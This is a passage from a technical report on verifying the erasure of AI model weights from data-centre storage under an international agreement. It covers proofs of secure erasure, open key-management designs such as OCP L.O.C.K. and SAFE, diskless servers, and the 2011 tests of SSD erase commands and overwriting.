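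The basic bound follows from the same counting as before. The device's M bits can take 2^M values, and each value determines how the device would answer all m possible questions. So at most 2^M of the 2^(mw) possible fills allow perfect answers. For any other fill, at least one block out of m is wrong, and a random question finds it with probability at least 1/m. This gives

chance of passing ≤ (1 − 1/m)^r + 2^(M − mw)

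The second term, which is usually negligible, covers the chance that the verifier happens to choose a fill the cheater can store perfectly. The first term is very conservative because it assumes only one wrong block, however much memory the cheater has kept back.

Bursuc and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, which applies when the cheater keeps back at least m + w bits, or M ≤ mw − m − w. Let c be the number of blocks that the device must get wrong, apart from rare lucky fills:

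c = (mw − m − w − M + 1) ÷ w, rounded up

chance of passing ≤ (1 − c/m)^r + m(m + 1) × 2^(−w)

The cheater has kept back mw − M bits. If the cheater just left blocks out, dividing this number by w would give the number of missing blocks. The proof allows for cleverer methods by subtracting roughly m + w bits before dividing. Most of this allowance is one bit per block, enough to record whether each block is right.

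For example, take a device with 8 KB of memory, or 65,536 bits, divided into 256 blocks of 256 bits. The cheater keeps back 10%, which is 6,554 bits, so M = 58,982. Then

c = (65,536 − 256 − 256 − 58,982 + 1) ÷ 256 = 23.6, which rounds up to 24

With 71 rounds, the chance of passing is at most

(1 − 24/256)^71 ≈ 0.0009

The added term, 256 × 257 × 2^(−256), is too small to matter. The basic bound gives about 0.76 for the same case, which is useless to a verifier. Bringing that bound below one in 1,000 would take 1,765 rounds.

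The number of rounds rises steeply as the verifier looks for smaller amounts of hidden data. The table shows the rounds needed to keep a cheater's chance of passing below one in 1,000 on the same device. The last column assumes a cheater who simply leaves out some of the random data, so it gives the minimum number of rounds a verifier would need.

| Memory kept back | Rounds needed under the tighter bound | Rounds needed if the cheater leaves blocks out |
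|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 10 |
| 25% | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 71 | 66 |
| 5% | 158 | 135 |
| 1% | 1,765 | 688 |

The proof is close to the best possible result except in the last row, where the allowance of m + w bits uses up most of the 655 bits the cheater keeps back. Bigger blocks solve this problem on a large memory. One bit per block is 0.4% of the memory with 256-bit blocks, but 0.003% with 4 KB blocks.

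The number of rounds depends mainly on the share of memory the prover keeps back, and hardly at all on the memory's total size. For a server with 15 TB of storage, catching a prover who keeps a 1 TB model would take about 100 rounds at the same level of confidence, and catching one who keeps 10 GB would take about 10,000. A treaty verifier who only has to deter a covert adversary might accept less confidence. On the 8 KB device, for example, 24 rounds would give a 90% chance of catching someone who keeps back a tenth of the memory.

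These results do not depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. The simple protocol uses no hash functions or encryption, and the proof holds even if the cheater has unlimited computing power. The protocol's drawback, as with Perito and Tsudik's, is that the verifier has to send as much data as the memory holds.

### Filling memory from a graph

The other two protocols in Bursuc and colleagues' paper avoid this by computing the fill from a short seed. The pyramid would not work with timed questions, because the device must do a long calculation before it can answer. In the new protocols, the device does the calculation first, stores m labels, and looks one up in each round.

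Because the seed determines every label, a device could also cheat by leaving some labels out and recomputing them when the verifier asks for them. The graph therefore has to make recomputation too slow to finish within the time limit. It also has to let an honest device fill its memory without much extra space.

Depth-robustness makes recomputation slow. Suppose the device should store m labels, and let γ be a minimum path length. The graph is (m, γ)-depth-robust if removing any j < m nodes still leaves at least m − j of the m final nodes at the end of an unbroken path of at least γ nodes. The removed nodes represent the labels, final or intermediate, that a cheater has stored. For each of those m − j final nodes, the cheater would have to compute at least γ hashes one after another.

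A small example is a graph of four separate chains with four nodes each:

- p1 → p2 → p3 → p4
- q1 → q2 → q3 → q4
- s1 → s2 → s3 → s4
- t1 → t2 → t3 → t4

The device should store the final labels p4, q4, s4 and t4. Suppose a cheater has room for only three labels. It could store p4, q4 and s4, or store p3 instead of p4 and quickly recompute p4 when needed. But each stored label helps with only one chain, so at least one chain has no stored label. If the verifier asks for the end of that chain, the cheater must compute four hashes in sequence. The graph is therefore (4, 4)-depth-robust. If the time limit allows only three hashes, the cheater fails at least one question in four.

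The device can compute the fill for the same graph in place. It works along one chain at a time and overwrites each label with the next, so it needs only the four blocks that will hold the final labels, plus a little working space. If the calculation needed much more space than the final labels occupy, an honest device could fill only part of its memory, and a cheater could use the rest for old data.

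Separate chains require a lot of computation if each path has to be long. With m chains of m nodes, the device computes m² hashes, even more than for the pyramid. Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph that has paths of at least m nodes but shares most of the computation between them. They connect small graphs into larger ones using butterfly graphs, which combine labels in pairs. The device can replace each pair of old labels with a pair of new ones, so it can do the whole calculation in place.

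| Way of computing the fill | Hashes for 8 KB | Hashes for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | 33,000 | 5.6 × 10^14 |
| Separate chains of m nodes | 66,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| Graph by Bursuc and colleagues | 38,000 | 4.4 × 10^10 |

These figures assume 256-bit labels. At 8 KB the new graph has no advantage over the pyramid, but at 1 GB it needs about 13,000 times fewer hashes. Bursuc and colleagues also offer a lighter version for devices that need more speed. It uses many small graphs with paths of 16 nodes, which cuts the number of hashes for 1 GB by a further factor of about 28. The shorter paths are enough only if the verifier's time limit is too short to compute 16 hashes in a row.

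For the graph protocols, the chance of passing is at most

(M′/m)^r + 2^(−w₀)

where M′ is roughly the number of labels that could fit in the cheater's M bits. Its exact value depends on what the cheater is allowed to do. Bursuc and colleagues' better result covers a "graph-restricted" cheater, who can compress, split and combine labels in any way but never makes a hash call or gives an answer based on a guess. For this cheater, w₀ = w and M′ = M/w, rounded up. On the 8 KB device with 10% kept back, 71 rounds leave a chance of about 0.0007.

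The result for an unrestricted cheater is weaker. If the cheater can make at most q hash calls in a round, then

w₀ = w − log₂ m − log₂ q

and M′ = M/w₀, rounded up. With q = 15, the chance of passing in the same example rises to about 0.018, and getting it back below one in 1,000 takes 123 rounds. The loss also grows with the memory. For 1 GB and 256-bit labels, the general bound gives no protection against a cheater who keeps back less than about 11%, however many rounds the verifier uses. Labels of 4,096 bits would reduce that to about 0.6%. Bursuc and colleagues regard their restricted cheater as plausible, but say that closing the gap needs more work.

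Other research supports their caution about restricting the cheater. Proofs about graphs often use a pebbling model, in which each stored label is a pebble on a node and a device must either keep a label whole or discard it. In *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model*, de Rezende, Engström and Reyzin (2026) constructed graphs on which a cheater can do significantly better than this model allows by storing combinations of labels. The bounds above still hold, because both let the cheater combine labels. But a verifier should not accept a new graph just because its designers have proved it secure in the pebbling model.

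Graphs of this kind also appear in proofs of space, which let a company show that it has set aside a certain amount of storage. *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders* compares these with proofs of erasure and notes that some proofs of space allow a verifier to check repeatedly that the data is still there, which could be useful between inspections. But a proof of space only has to show that the prover is using at least a certain amount of memory, whereas a proof of erasure has to show that almost no memory is left over. According to Bursuc and colleagues, existing proofs of space need roughly m × log m blocks of memory to prove that m are in use. That is acceptable for a storage company, but in an erasure test the extra blocks could hold old data.

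### What the proofs assume

Above all, the verifier must know how much memory the device has. Perito and Tsudik assume a fixed amount and rule out changes to the hardware, adding that software checks are in general impossible if the owner can modify it. Bursuc and colleagues likewise take the size, mw, as given. None of the protocols measures it. If the device had an extra megabyte, it could store the whole fill, answer every question correctly and still keep old data in the extra space. The size is easy to establish for a microcontroller with a published memory map, but harder for a flash drive with capacity that its host cannot address.

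The device also needs some memory to run the test. Perito and Tsudik put the program in read-only memory, which malware can read but not change. They include the contents of the small working area in the checksum, since the verifier can calculate what that area should contain. Bursuc and colleagues' test program for the graph protocol took up 3.4 KB. That would be a small loss on most computers, but the verifier still has to make sure nothing else is using the space.

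The timed protocols rely on any helper being too far away to answer within the limit. This may be realistic for a sensor in a field, but in a data centre the next server could be a metre away, with plenty of memory and a fast connection. The verifier would have to fill and test all the nearby memory at once, or disconnect it. The time limit also has to be long enough for an honest device to look up a block, and any spare time gives a cheater a chance to consult a helper or recompute a label. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven erasure protocols on microcontrollers, but erased at most 8 KB at a time.

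Bursuc and colleagues also assume that the verifier knows which device is answering, for example by seeing it. The device has no secret key to identify it, since a cheater could copy one. The proofs for the graph protocols treat the hash function as a random oracle, a perfectly random function that everyone can use only by submitting inputs and receiving outputs. Cryptographers often make this assumption, but no real hash function satisfies it exactly.

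A successful test applies only to the memory the verifier tested. The distant helper in the security experiment has unlimited storage, so it could keep a copy of the old data and send it back after the test. This matters little when removing malware from a sensor, because the owner wants the malware gone and can install clean software. But a treaty verifier would need network taps to catch those transfers.

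Finally, the protocols were not designed to protect against someone taking the device apart. Bursuc and colleagues state that a proof of secure erasure "is not a data erasure tool", meaning a tool that makes data unrecoverable even by advanced forensic techniques. Gil-Pons and colleagues draw the same distinction and explain that removing malware does not require irreversible erasure. Traces that the device's own software cannot read are harmless to an owner removing a virus, but a prover who wants to recover old data might have the equipment and time to look for them.

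## The case for changing or removing the drives

Erase commands and proofs of erasure both go through the drive's controller, which may misreport an erase or manage flash that the test never reaches. On a third view, neither method can be conclusive while a closed controller sits between the verifier and the flash chips, so the hardware has to change. The options range from drives that an outsider can inspect to servers with no drives.

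### Drives that an inspector can check

An inspector can bypass the controller by taking a drive apart and reading its flash chips directly, but the results can be hard to interpret. Wei and Swanson, in *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*, describe a test for the US Coast Guard, which wanted to use the same removable drives on classified and unclassified missions. They wrote a recognizable pattern to the drives, had the Coast Guard sanitize them, and then looked for the pattern. The sanitization had erased 99% of the flash, but the other 1% contained data that could have been an encrypted copy of the pattern. The manufacturer's engineers had to write a report to establish that this data was firmware and metadata. On a server with 15 TB of storage, an unexplained 1% would be 150 GB, and a treaty verifier might not trust a manufacturer in the prover's country to explain it.

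Swanson and Wei (2011), in *SAFE*, proposed a drive whose flash is completely blank for a time after each erase. SAFE stands for Scramble and Finally Erase, and it applies to drives that encrypt everything they store:

1. The controller destroys the encryption key. The drive is now "keyless" and cannot encrypt or decrypt anything.
2. The controller erases every block, writes a known pattern over every page, and erases every block again. The drive is now "verifiable".
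3. An inspector can take the drive apart and check that the chips are blank.
4. If nobody takes the drive apart, the host sends another command, and the controller writes its metadata back and returns the drive to use.

An ordinary drive erases the user's data and rewrites its own metadata in a single operation, so an inspector can never see the flash blank. In 2024, NVMe added a Media Verification state that pauses a drive between erasing and normal use, but in that state the host reads the flash through the controller.

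Checking a SAFE drive does not require the manufacturer's design documents, and Swanson and Wei estimated that it would take less than a day. The chip reader that Wei and colleagues built cost $1,000, and they thought a simpler version would cost $200. Confirming that a controller has destroyed a key is much harder. According to Swanson and Wei, a reviewer would have to identify every memory in the controller that had held the key or values derived from it, learn how the manufacturer made those memories (since some retain traces of old data), and review the whole design. The reviewer would have to repeat this for each model, and more than 100 companies were making SSDs at the time.

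Erasing was quick on the drives of 2011. Erasing a 4-gigabit chip took about 13 seconds and filling one took about 2.1 minutes, and a drive can work on many chips at once. Swanson and Wei therefore estimated tens of seconds for flash that stores several bits per cell, because a single erase may be enough. They estimated a few minutes for flash that stores one bit per cell, because it needs the full sequence. A large modern drive that needed the full sequence would take longer, since writing a pattern over 33 TB of flash at 10 GB per second takes about 55 minutes.

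The main drawback for a treaty is that inspection destroys the drive, so a verifier could inspect only a sample. Cankaya calculates that checking 300 randomly chosen items gives a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of the total. But a prover hiding a 1 TB model may need only one drive. In a cluster with 10,000 drives, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including that drive. If the prover hid data this way at each of 12 monthly wipes, the verifier would have about a 31% chance of catching it at least once, and the 12 inspections would destroy 3,600 drives. Whether that chance deters a covert adversary depends on the penalty.

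The verifier must also make sure that nobody swaps or rewrites the drives between the erase and the inspection. The flash chips contain their own circuits, so an inspector reading them through their pins still has to trust that they return everything they hold. SAFE is still a proposal, and a manufacturer would have to add the new states to its drives before a verifier could use them.

### Scrubbing old data as the drive works

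SAFE clears a drive all at once. Wei and colleagues also designed controllers that would stop old data from building up. Writing to flash can change 1s to 0s without erasing the block, so a controller can destroy an out-of-date page by filling it with 0s, which they call scrubbing. If the controller scrubbed the old page every time the host replaced data, the spare area would contain no stale copies.

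Chip manufacturers require controllers to write the pages of a block in order, because writing to one page can disturb its neighbours. Scrubbing breaks this rule, so Wei and colleagues tested it on 16 chips from six manufacturers. On single-level chips, which store one bit per cell, it caused no errors. On multi-level chips, which stored two bits per cell, scrubbing a page always corrupted one other page, because the two pages shared cells. Before scrubbing a page, a controller would have to move the other page's data elsewhere.

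Scrubbing also caused errors in other pages of the block on some chips. Of the nine multi-level chips, three showed no such errors, five began to show them after 2 to 46 scrubs, and one had errors even without scrubbing. The number of scrubs a block can tolerate is its scrub budget. A controller that reaches this limit must copy the block's current data elsewhere and erase the block.

Wei and colleagues then simulated a 16 GB drive with 15% spare flash, using recorded activity from databases, software builds and other programs. The table shows the overhead of immediate scrubbing, in which a write does not finish until the controller has scrubbed the old page. Figures are relative to a drive without scrubbing.

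| Flash | Scrubs allowed per block | Average write delay | Longest run time | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level | Every page | 1× or about 2× | Not given | 1× |
| Multi-level | 64 | 2.0× | 3.2× | 2.0× |
| Multi-level | 16 | 6.4× | 11.0× | 5.1× |
| Multi-level | None, erases only | 130× | Not given | Not given |

The paper gives conflicting figures for single-level flash. It reports no loss of performance in the text, but a write delay of about twice the normal level in the caption to a graph.

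Background scrubbing lets each write finish first. This barely slowed programs that left the drive idle at times. For busy databases it was far worse than immediate scrubbing, with write delays rising 85-fold on a budget of 64 scrubs and 126-fold on a budget of 16. A third version leaves normal writes alone and scrubs a range of addresses only on command. Clearing 1 GB this way took at most 22 seconds in the simulation.

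These results are unpromising for today's drives. The densest chips had the smallest scrubbing budgets, and flash has become much denser since 2011, with three or more bits per cell now common in data-centre drives. Scrubbing also does little by itself to convince a suspicious verifier, because the drive's own controller does it. It would help an inspector who takes drives apart, since a drive that scrubs correctly should never contain a stale copy. Wei and colleagues tested scrubbing on real chips but only simulated the controllers.

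### Open key management

The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, is working on a more practical change. Its L.O.C.K. design (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key management) moves the encryption keys out of the drive's ordinary firmware and into a separate block with a public design. Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

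L.O.C.K. was designed to solve a problem for honest owners. According to its specification from OCP (2025), cloud providers destroy drives by default before they leave the data centre, because they do not generally trust cryptographic erase. The design is meant to give them enough confidence to reuse or recycle drives instead. Slides from Future of Memory and Storage (2024), an industry conference, list the weaknesses of the existing approach: key management varies in quality between drives, is tedious to audit, and is extremely difficult to fix after deployment.

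L.O.C.K. builds on Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips. In a L.O.C.K. drive, this block creates the media encryption keys and loads them into the encryption engine, the circuit that encrypts data on its way to the flash. The drive's firmware can ask for a key to be loaded or removed, but it never sees the key. Two "epoch keys" protect all the media keys on the drive:

- The hard epoch key comes from a random seed stored in fuses inside the chip. To destroy the seed, the drive blows every fuse that holds it.
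- The soft epoch key is a random number that the drive's firmware keeps in rewritable storage, such as flash.

The block combines the two with a key that the data's owner controls:

secret = F(hard epoch key, soft epoch key, owner's key)

F is a function whose output nobody can predict without all its inputs. The secret either encrypts a randomly generated media key or is used to derive the media key. Destroying either epoch key therefore makes everything encrypted under those media keys unreadable, including stale copies in hidden flash.

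The owner of a working L.O.C.K. drive never has the media key, which addresses the worry that the owner has kept a copy. Some systems let the host supply its own keys, but the L.O.C.K. block mixes those with secrets held in the drive before using them.

The drive can also produce evidence of the erase. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the Caliptra block returns a signed report containing that number and the state of both epoch keys. The random number prevents the prover from replaying an old report. Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen (2025) explain in *OCP LOCK Integration* that the report can prove cryptographically whether the drive contains user data, because the drive will not store user data while the keys are missing.

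That conclusion depends on parts of the drive that the open block does not control. The block determines the state of the hard key using start-up code that ordinary firmware cannot change, but it takes the state of the soft key from the firmware. The manufacturer designs the encryption engine, and the firmware assigns keys to addresses. The report is evidence that certain keys no longer exist, but it does not cover data that the firmware stored without using those keys.

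OCP expects products that use L.O.C.K. to undergo an outside review of how the firmware uses the block. The review programme, S.A.F.E., is unrelated to Swanson and Wei's proposal of the same name. SNIA (2025) describes the programme as a shared framework that spares customers from repeating one another's firmware audits. A treaty verifier would presumably want to choose its own auditors and then check that the prover's drives run the audited firmware.

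The number of hard erases is also limited. OCP requires between 4 and 16 slots for seeds, and the drive can use each slot only once. A verifier who ordered a hard erase every week would use up the slots in 4 to 16 weeks. The owner can then permanently switch the drive to a mode in which the hard key is always available, leaving only soft erases. These provide weaker evidence because they rely on the firmware to remove every copy of a key from flash.

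Another feature might suit a treaty better. It lets an outside party hold an additional key that the drive needs to unlock the data, and check that the drive is using that key. OCP intended it for remote key servers, but a verifier could hold such a key and withhold it between approved jobs. The prover could not then read the data without the verifier's agreement, and no fuses would have to be blown. This still depends on the drive using the feature for all its data.

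OCP considers very capable attackers, including states that steal drives, take them apart and run their own firmware on them, but it aims to protect the owner's data from these attackers. Under a treaty, the owner is the suspect and may have influence over the manufacturer.

L.O.C.K. is further along than SAFE. OCP published version 1.0 of the specification in September 2025 and describes the design as a commitment for Google's and Microsoft's storage products. OCP expects no measurable effect on efficiency. The main cost is therefore replacing drives, since the design needs a new controller chip. When OCP published the specification, nobody had yet written the firmware for the key block. CHIPS Alliance (2026), which hosts the open-source code, listed a session on the remaining gaps between L.O.C.K. and the FIPS requirements for encryption modules in its programme for an October conference.

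### Flash that the host manages

Another approach is to move some of the controller's work to the host. An open-channel drive exposes its flash layout to the host, which controls where data is written. The host also keeps the address map and performs garbage collection, so it can locate stale copies and control when they are erased. A verifier could then examine the host's software, which is easier to inspect and replace than a drive's firmware.

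Zoned drives move only part of the controller's work to the host. The drive presents its storage as large zones, and the host writes each zone from beginning to end and resets the whole zone before reusing it. The controller no longer needs a detailed map of small pages or as much spare flash for garbage collection, so a proof of erasure could cover a larger share of the chips.

The controller keeps some control in both cases. On a zoned drive, it still chooses which physical blocks make up each zone, replaces worn-out blocks, corrects errors and stores its own firmware. An open-channel drive can expose more to the host, but its controller still handles the electrical work of reading and writing, and it may hide defective blocks. A verifier would have less hidden flash to worry about, but would still rely on information from the drive, because the host learns the size and layout of the flash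 from the controller.

Both kinds of drive have existed as products. Open-channel drives never became common, and Linux dropped its support for them in 2021. Zoned drives are part of the NVMe standards, but the host's software has to write in the required order, so an operator may need to change its file systems or applications. Switching to zoned drives would probably take less work than designing a new controller, but it would also help a verifier less.

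### Servers without drives

An AI server may not need its own SSDs. If a compute tray (one of the removable units that hold the processors in a rack) contained only memory that loses its contents without power, a verifier could fill and test that memory without having to deal with hidden flash in the drives.

samdorey names this as a question for future work at Amodo Design, asking which data-centre layouts would keep storage separate from the trays and how a verifier would wipe them. Speed is part of the motivation, since the estimated wipe time for a GB200 tray is 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them.

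Some of the practical steps are straightforward. Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Part II* of a series on hardware for verifying AI agreements that NVL72 trays, which use Nvidia's GB200 chips, have eight drive slots, some of which may be unused. A tray without drives would have to load its operating system over the network. samdorey's team did this in an early experiment with a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, which received a new copy of the wiping software each time it started.

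The old data would still exist in the separate storage unit, but the verifier could disconnect that unit during the wipe. Afterwards, anything the trays read from it, including a half-trained model, would have to pass through a network tap on the connecting cable. The verifier would not need to know how much flash the unit contained.

However, the taps would have more traffic to monitor. At 400 gigabits per second, the speed samdorey gives for an ordinary data-centre link, loading a 1 TB model takes about 20 seconds. That delay is minor for a server that loads a model once and answers questions with it for days. Training is harder, because the cluster regularly saves copies of the model and may read large amounts of data. Cankaya expects taps on storage networks to be costly enough that a verifier might have to sample the traffic, and reports that Amodo Design is still investigating whether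 passive taps work at the speeds of these links.

The verifier would also have to confirm that the trays contain no other large store of data. Flash chips are small, so inspectors would have to open the trays as well as check that the drive slots are empty. Motherboards and network adapters have some flash for firmware, which the verifier would have to measure or limit. But inspectors can look for hardware that should not be there without understanding what a controller's firmware does.

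Diskless servers and networked storage are both ordinary products, but no tested design yet combines them with taps and memory wipes for this purpose. The cost would depend largely on how much the operator's work relies on fast local storage.

### Physical destruction

Destroying the drives removes the need to know how much flash they contain. The US National Security Agency, for instance, requires solid-state devices that have held classified data to be reduced to particles of about 2 mm. Degaussing, which wipes hard disks with a strong magnetic field, is not a substitute. When Wei and colleagues degaussed flash chips, the data survived on every chip.

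A verifier could watch the destruction and compare each drive's serial number with a list. It would still have to trust that the list was complete, that nobody had swapped a drive beforehand, and that the prover had not copied the data elsewhere. Guards, cameras and network taps can help with all three without requiring trust in the drive's controller.

Cloud providers already routinely destroy drives when they retire them, but destroying drives for every wipe would be very expensive if wipes were frequent. An operator that normally replaces its drives every five years would need 60 times as many if a verifier had them destroyed every month. New drives also have hidden flash, which could arrive with data already in it, so the verifier would have to choose the replacements at random from ordinary stock or supervise their supply. Destruction therefore makes more sense as a single step, for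 example when an agreement begins or when a cluster leaves service.

### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

SAFE, L.O.C.K. and host-managed flash all require the verifier to trust some chips in the drive. Under Cankaya's rule, a state should trust only chips made in its own country, because inspection cannot show that a rival's chips are safe.

One reason to change or remove the drives is that sabotage in a chip can be very hard to detect. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can weaken a circuit by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple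 chips.

If this is right, an open design like L.O.C.K. gives a rival less assurance than it gives a cloud provider. Anyone can study the published design, but a verifier cannot easily prove that the chip in a particular drive matches it, because the signed report comes from that same chip. SAFE does better because inspectors read the flash with their own equipment, although the flash chips may still come from the other side.

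Cankaya would build verification from pairs of devices instead. Each side trusts only its own processor, and the system releases a result only if the processors agree. The components that both sides must trust are simple enough to examine, such as a fibre splitter, which Cankaya describes as "glass touching glass". Cankaya also wants equipment that verifiers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%.

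Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic about new chips. They propose an open-source processor that would monitor each AI chip and check its work against agreed rules, inside a tamper-evident enclosure. They think building it into the AI chip would be most secure, since signals that never leave the chip would be harder to alter. But they estimate that chips with this feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, with 1 to 4 years spent changing the designs and the rest waiting for the old chips to become obsolete. They therefore also consider retrofits, which would be quicker to deploy but easier to detach.

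Drives fall between these cases. A L.O.C.K. drive needs a new controller chip, but once manufacturers produce it, an operator can plug it into an existing server without waiting for a new generation of AI chips. Cankaya's concern about delay is therefore weaker for drives than for AI processors. Trust remains a problem, and how serious it is depends on who makes the drives. The named contributors to L.O.C.K. are mostly American, South Korean and Japanese companies. An American verifier inspecting a Chinese cluster might accept drives from an American factory, but the Chinese operator would have to keep its model weights on a rival's hardware. A Chinese verifier inspecting an American cluster would have little reason to trust the same drives.

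Cankaya's rule makes sense even against a covert adversary, because sabotage that inspectors are very unlikely to find carries little risk. A stronger objection to the rule is that a prover would have to arrange the sabotage while the chips were being designed or made, perhaps years before an agreement. A state without its own drive industry might be unable to do that, in which case a verifier could concentrate on altered firmware and swapped parts. For a state that does make its own drives, removing them from the compute trays fits Cankaya's requirements better than redesigning them, because it uses existing equipment and does not require a drive controller that both sides trust.

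## Do erase commands, overwriting and key destruction clear the drive?

In the main public test of erasure on solid-state drives, from 2011, Wei and colleagues tried to clear drives in several ways and then read the flash chips directly, bypassing the controller. Erase commands worked on some drives and failed on others, and one drive reported success without erasing anything. Overwriting a whole drive twice usually cleared it, but not always. Later researchers have mostly studied USB sticks, individual chips and drive encryption, so there is little public evidence about the drives in a modern AI server.

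### How the 2011 tests worked

Wei and colleagues first filled each drive with a pattern that would be easy to recognize later. Each copy of the pattern, which they called a fingerprint, was 88 bytes long and contained a serial number, a checksum and a label identifying the round of writing. A 512-byte sector held five copies. Before testing an erase command, they wrote to the entire drive several times so that fingerprints would also fill as much of the spare flash as possible.

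After running the erase method, the researchers took the drive apart and read each chip through its pins. The fingerprints had a regular structure, so the researchers could recognize them even when a controller had split the data between chips or inverted the bits. The labels showed which round of writing any surviving data came from.

This method has trouble with drives whose controllers encrypt data before storing it, because the fingerprints then look like noise on the chips whether or not the key still exists. Wei and colleagues also looked only for data that a chip would return in an ordinary read, not for faint electrical traces in erased cells.

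### Built-in commands

Eight of the 12 drives accepted the ATA Security Erase command:

| Result of ATA Security Erase | Number of drives |
|---|---|
| Erased the data | 4 |
| Worked only if the firmware had recently restarted, and otherwise reported a failure | 2 |
| Reported success, but all the data remained | 1 |
| Encrypted the data, so the result was unclear | 1 |
| Did not accept the command | 4 |

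The drive that falsely reported success still held a file system intact enough for a computer to open. The two unreliable drives sometimes erased only the first address, but they reported the failure correctly. An honest owner would know from that report to try something else, but would get no such warning from the drive that reported success.

Three of the four successes are less clear than they look because the drives encrypt their data. Wei and colleagues excluded these drives from the overwriting tests for that reason, but they do not explain how they judged whether the erase command had worked on them. The drives' controllers may have erased the flash as well as changing the key, which would leave visibly blank chips. If the controllers changed only the key, just one of the four drives clearly passed.

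The sample is also too small to show how common false reports are. The paper counts the results from seven drives as clear, and one of those drives reported a false success. If the seven were a random sample of all drives, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 0.4% to 58%. Wei and colleagues concluded that each implementation must be tested before anyone relies on it.

None of the 12 drives supported the newer Sanitize command, because its ATA definition was still a draft. The 2011 results therefore cover an older command than the ones manufacturers and standards bodies now recommend.

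### Overwriting the whole drive

Wei and colleagues tested overwriting on the eight drives that did not encrypt. They wrote to every address 20 times, using a new label for each pass, and then counted how many passes had left traces on the chips. One drive needed a single pass to remove the original data, and six needed two. On the last drive, about 1 GB of the data, or 1%, remained after 20 passes.

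They also tried a commercial program that makes four passes. It cleared one drive completely when they had first filled the drive in address order, but one fingerprint survived when they had filled it in random order. They could not test this much further because each test destroyed a drive and a single pass in random order took between 58 and 140 hours on some drives.

Overwriting a drive twice is usually enough. Suppose a drive has 100 GB of addressable storage and 25 GB of spare flash. During the first pass, the controller writes new data to the spare blocks, then reuses other blocks as their contents go out of date. Up to 25 GB of old data can remain in the spare pool after this pass. The second pass needs another 100 GB of fresh space, so the controller normally has to erase those blocks too, although the host cannot force the controller to use every block.

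The drive that kept 1% of its data suggests that a controller can skip the same blocks on every pass. If each pass had been equally likely to erase any data that remained, it would have had to miss 79% of that data for 1% to survive 20 passes. Such a high miss rate is hard to reconcile with the other drives, which were clear after one or two passes. So a verifier cannot assume that repeated overwriting will eventually reach everything.

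Nobody has measured whether current drives behave this way. If 1% of the data on a 30.72 TB drive survived, that would be about 300 GB, enough for the weights of a 150-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

The data used for overwriting also matters because some controllers compress it. A long run of zeros may therefore take up very little flash and leave old blocks untouched. Wei and colleagues suggest overwriting with random data instead, as a proof of secure erasure does. They could not test this because the only drive that seemed to compress data also encrypted it.

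### Overwriting part of the drive

Overwriting is much less effective when the owner wants to erase only some files. Wei and colleagues filled 1 GB files with fingerprints, applied a different erasure method to each, and searched the chips for the fingerprints. They repeated the experiment three times with the methods in different orders, because a later method might overwrite what an earlier one had missed. The table shows some of the results.

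| Method | Data left on SSDs | Data left on a USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| US Department of Defense, seven passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| Gutmann, 35 passes | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
| British government baseline | 6.3–58.3% | 0.6% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X secure erase | 67.0% | 9.8% |

The paper's text reports that 4 to 75% of the data remained on SATA SSDs after overwriting. This range appears to cover only the worst run for each overwriting method, since some runs left as little as 0.01%. No method cleared the SSDs every time. Overwriting a file does not reach its stale copies, and Wei and colleagues found up to 16 of these for some small files.

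Overwriting the free space left most of the deleted data on the drives tested. Researchers filled the drives with small and large files, deleted the small ones, and overwrote the free space 100 times. On an SSD, 87% of the deleted data remained when there was 20 MB of free space, and 79% remained when there was 19.8 GB. On a USB drive, between 53% and 64% remained. Rearranging the remaining files to make the controller reuse more blocks made almost no difference.

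This gives a verifier a reason to have the prover overwrite every address. If a wipe left the operating system and some approved files in place, the controller would have to reuse fewer blocks.

Wei and colleagues tested degaussing on seven chips, including some that stored one, two and three bits per cell. They hoped the degausser's magnetic field might induce currents strong enough to damage the chips, but all the data survived.

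### The Coast Guard's removable drives

The Coast Guard test that Wei and Swanson described in 2012 used the same approach on drives in service. The drives belonged to a NATO system that lets different organizations share one type of removable storage. The Coast Guard needed to clear them between missions, at the end of their lives, and in emergencies such as a plane crash.

According to the manufacturer, the unerased 1% of the flash held firmware and metadata, so the test was not evidence of a failed erase. Wei and Swanson note that the company selling a drive may not have designed its controller, and that someone still has to interpret any report its engineers produce. They conclude that a drive containing only zeros is the easiest to verify.

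### What has changed since 2011

The drive that kept 1% of its data held roughly 100 GB, while current data-centre drives hold up to 122 TB. Manufacturers now stack flash cells in many layers, a design known as 3D NAND. Buddhanoy (2026) explains in a doctoral dissertation, *Security Vulnerabilities in 3D NAND Flash Memory*, that each generation of 3D flash has had larger blocks. The controller must therefore move more current data before it can erase a block. Controllers put off this work to save time and reduce wear, so old data stays in the chips for longer.

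Erase commands have improved since Wei and colleagues tested drives in 2011. None of those drives supported Sanitize, and the researchers found no provision for checking an erase in the ATA and SCSI standards of the time. The standards now include Sanitize and an optional way to read an NVMe drive's media after an erase.

Official advice has changed too. In 2011, NIST's guidelines recommended overwriting flash, the US Air Force recommended the manufacturer's erase procedure, and the US Defense Security Service recommended a "full chip erase", which seemed to apply to chips, not complete drives. NIST now warns that overwriting cannot feasibly remove all earlier data from a drive with spare flash.

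More drives also encrypt everything they store, which makes the 2011 method harder to repeat. Wei and colleagues predicted that encryption would make checking more difficult, and that difficulty may be one reason so few people have published similar tests since.

### Tests of newer drives

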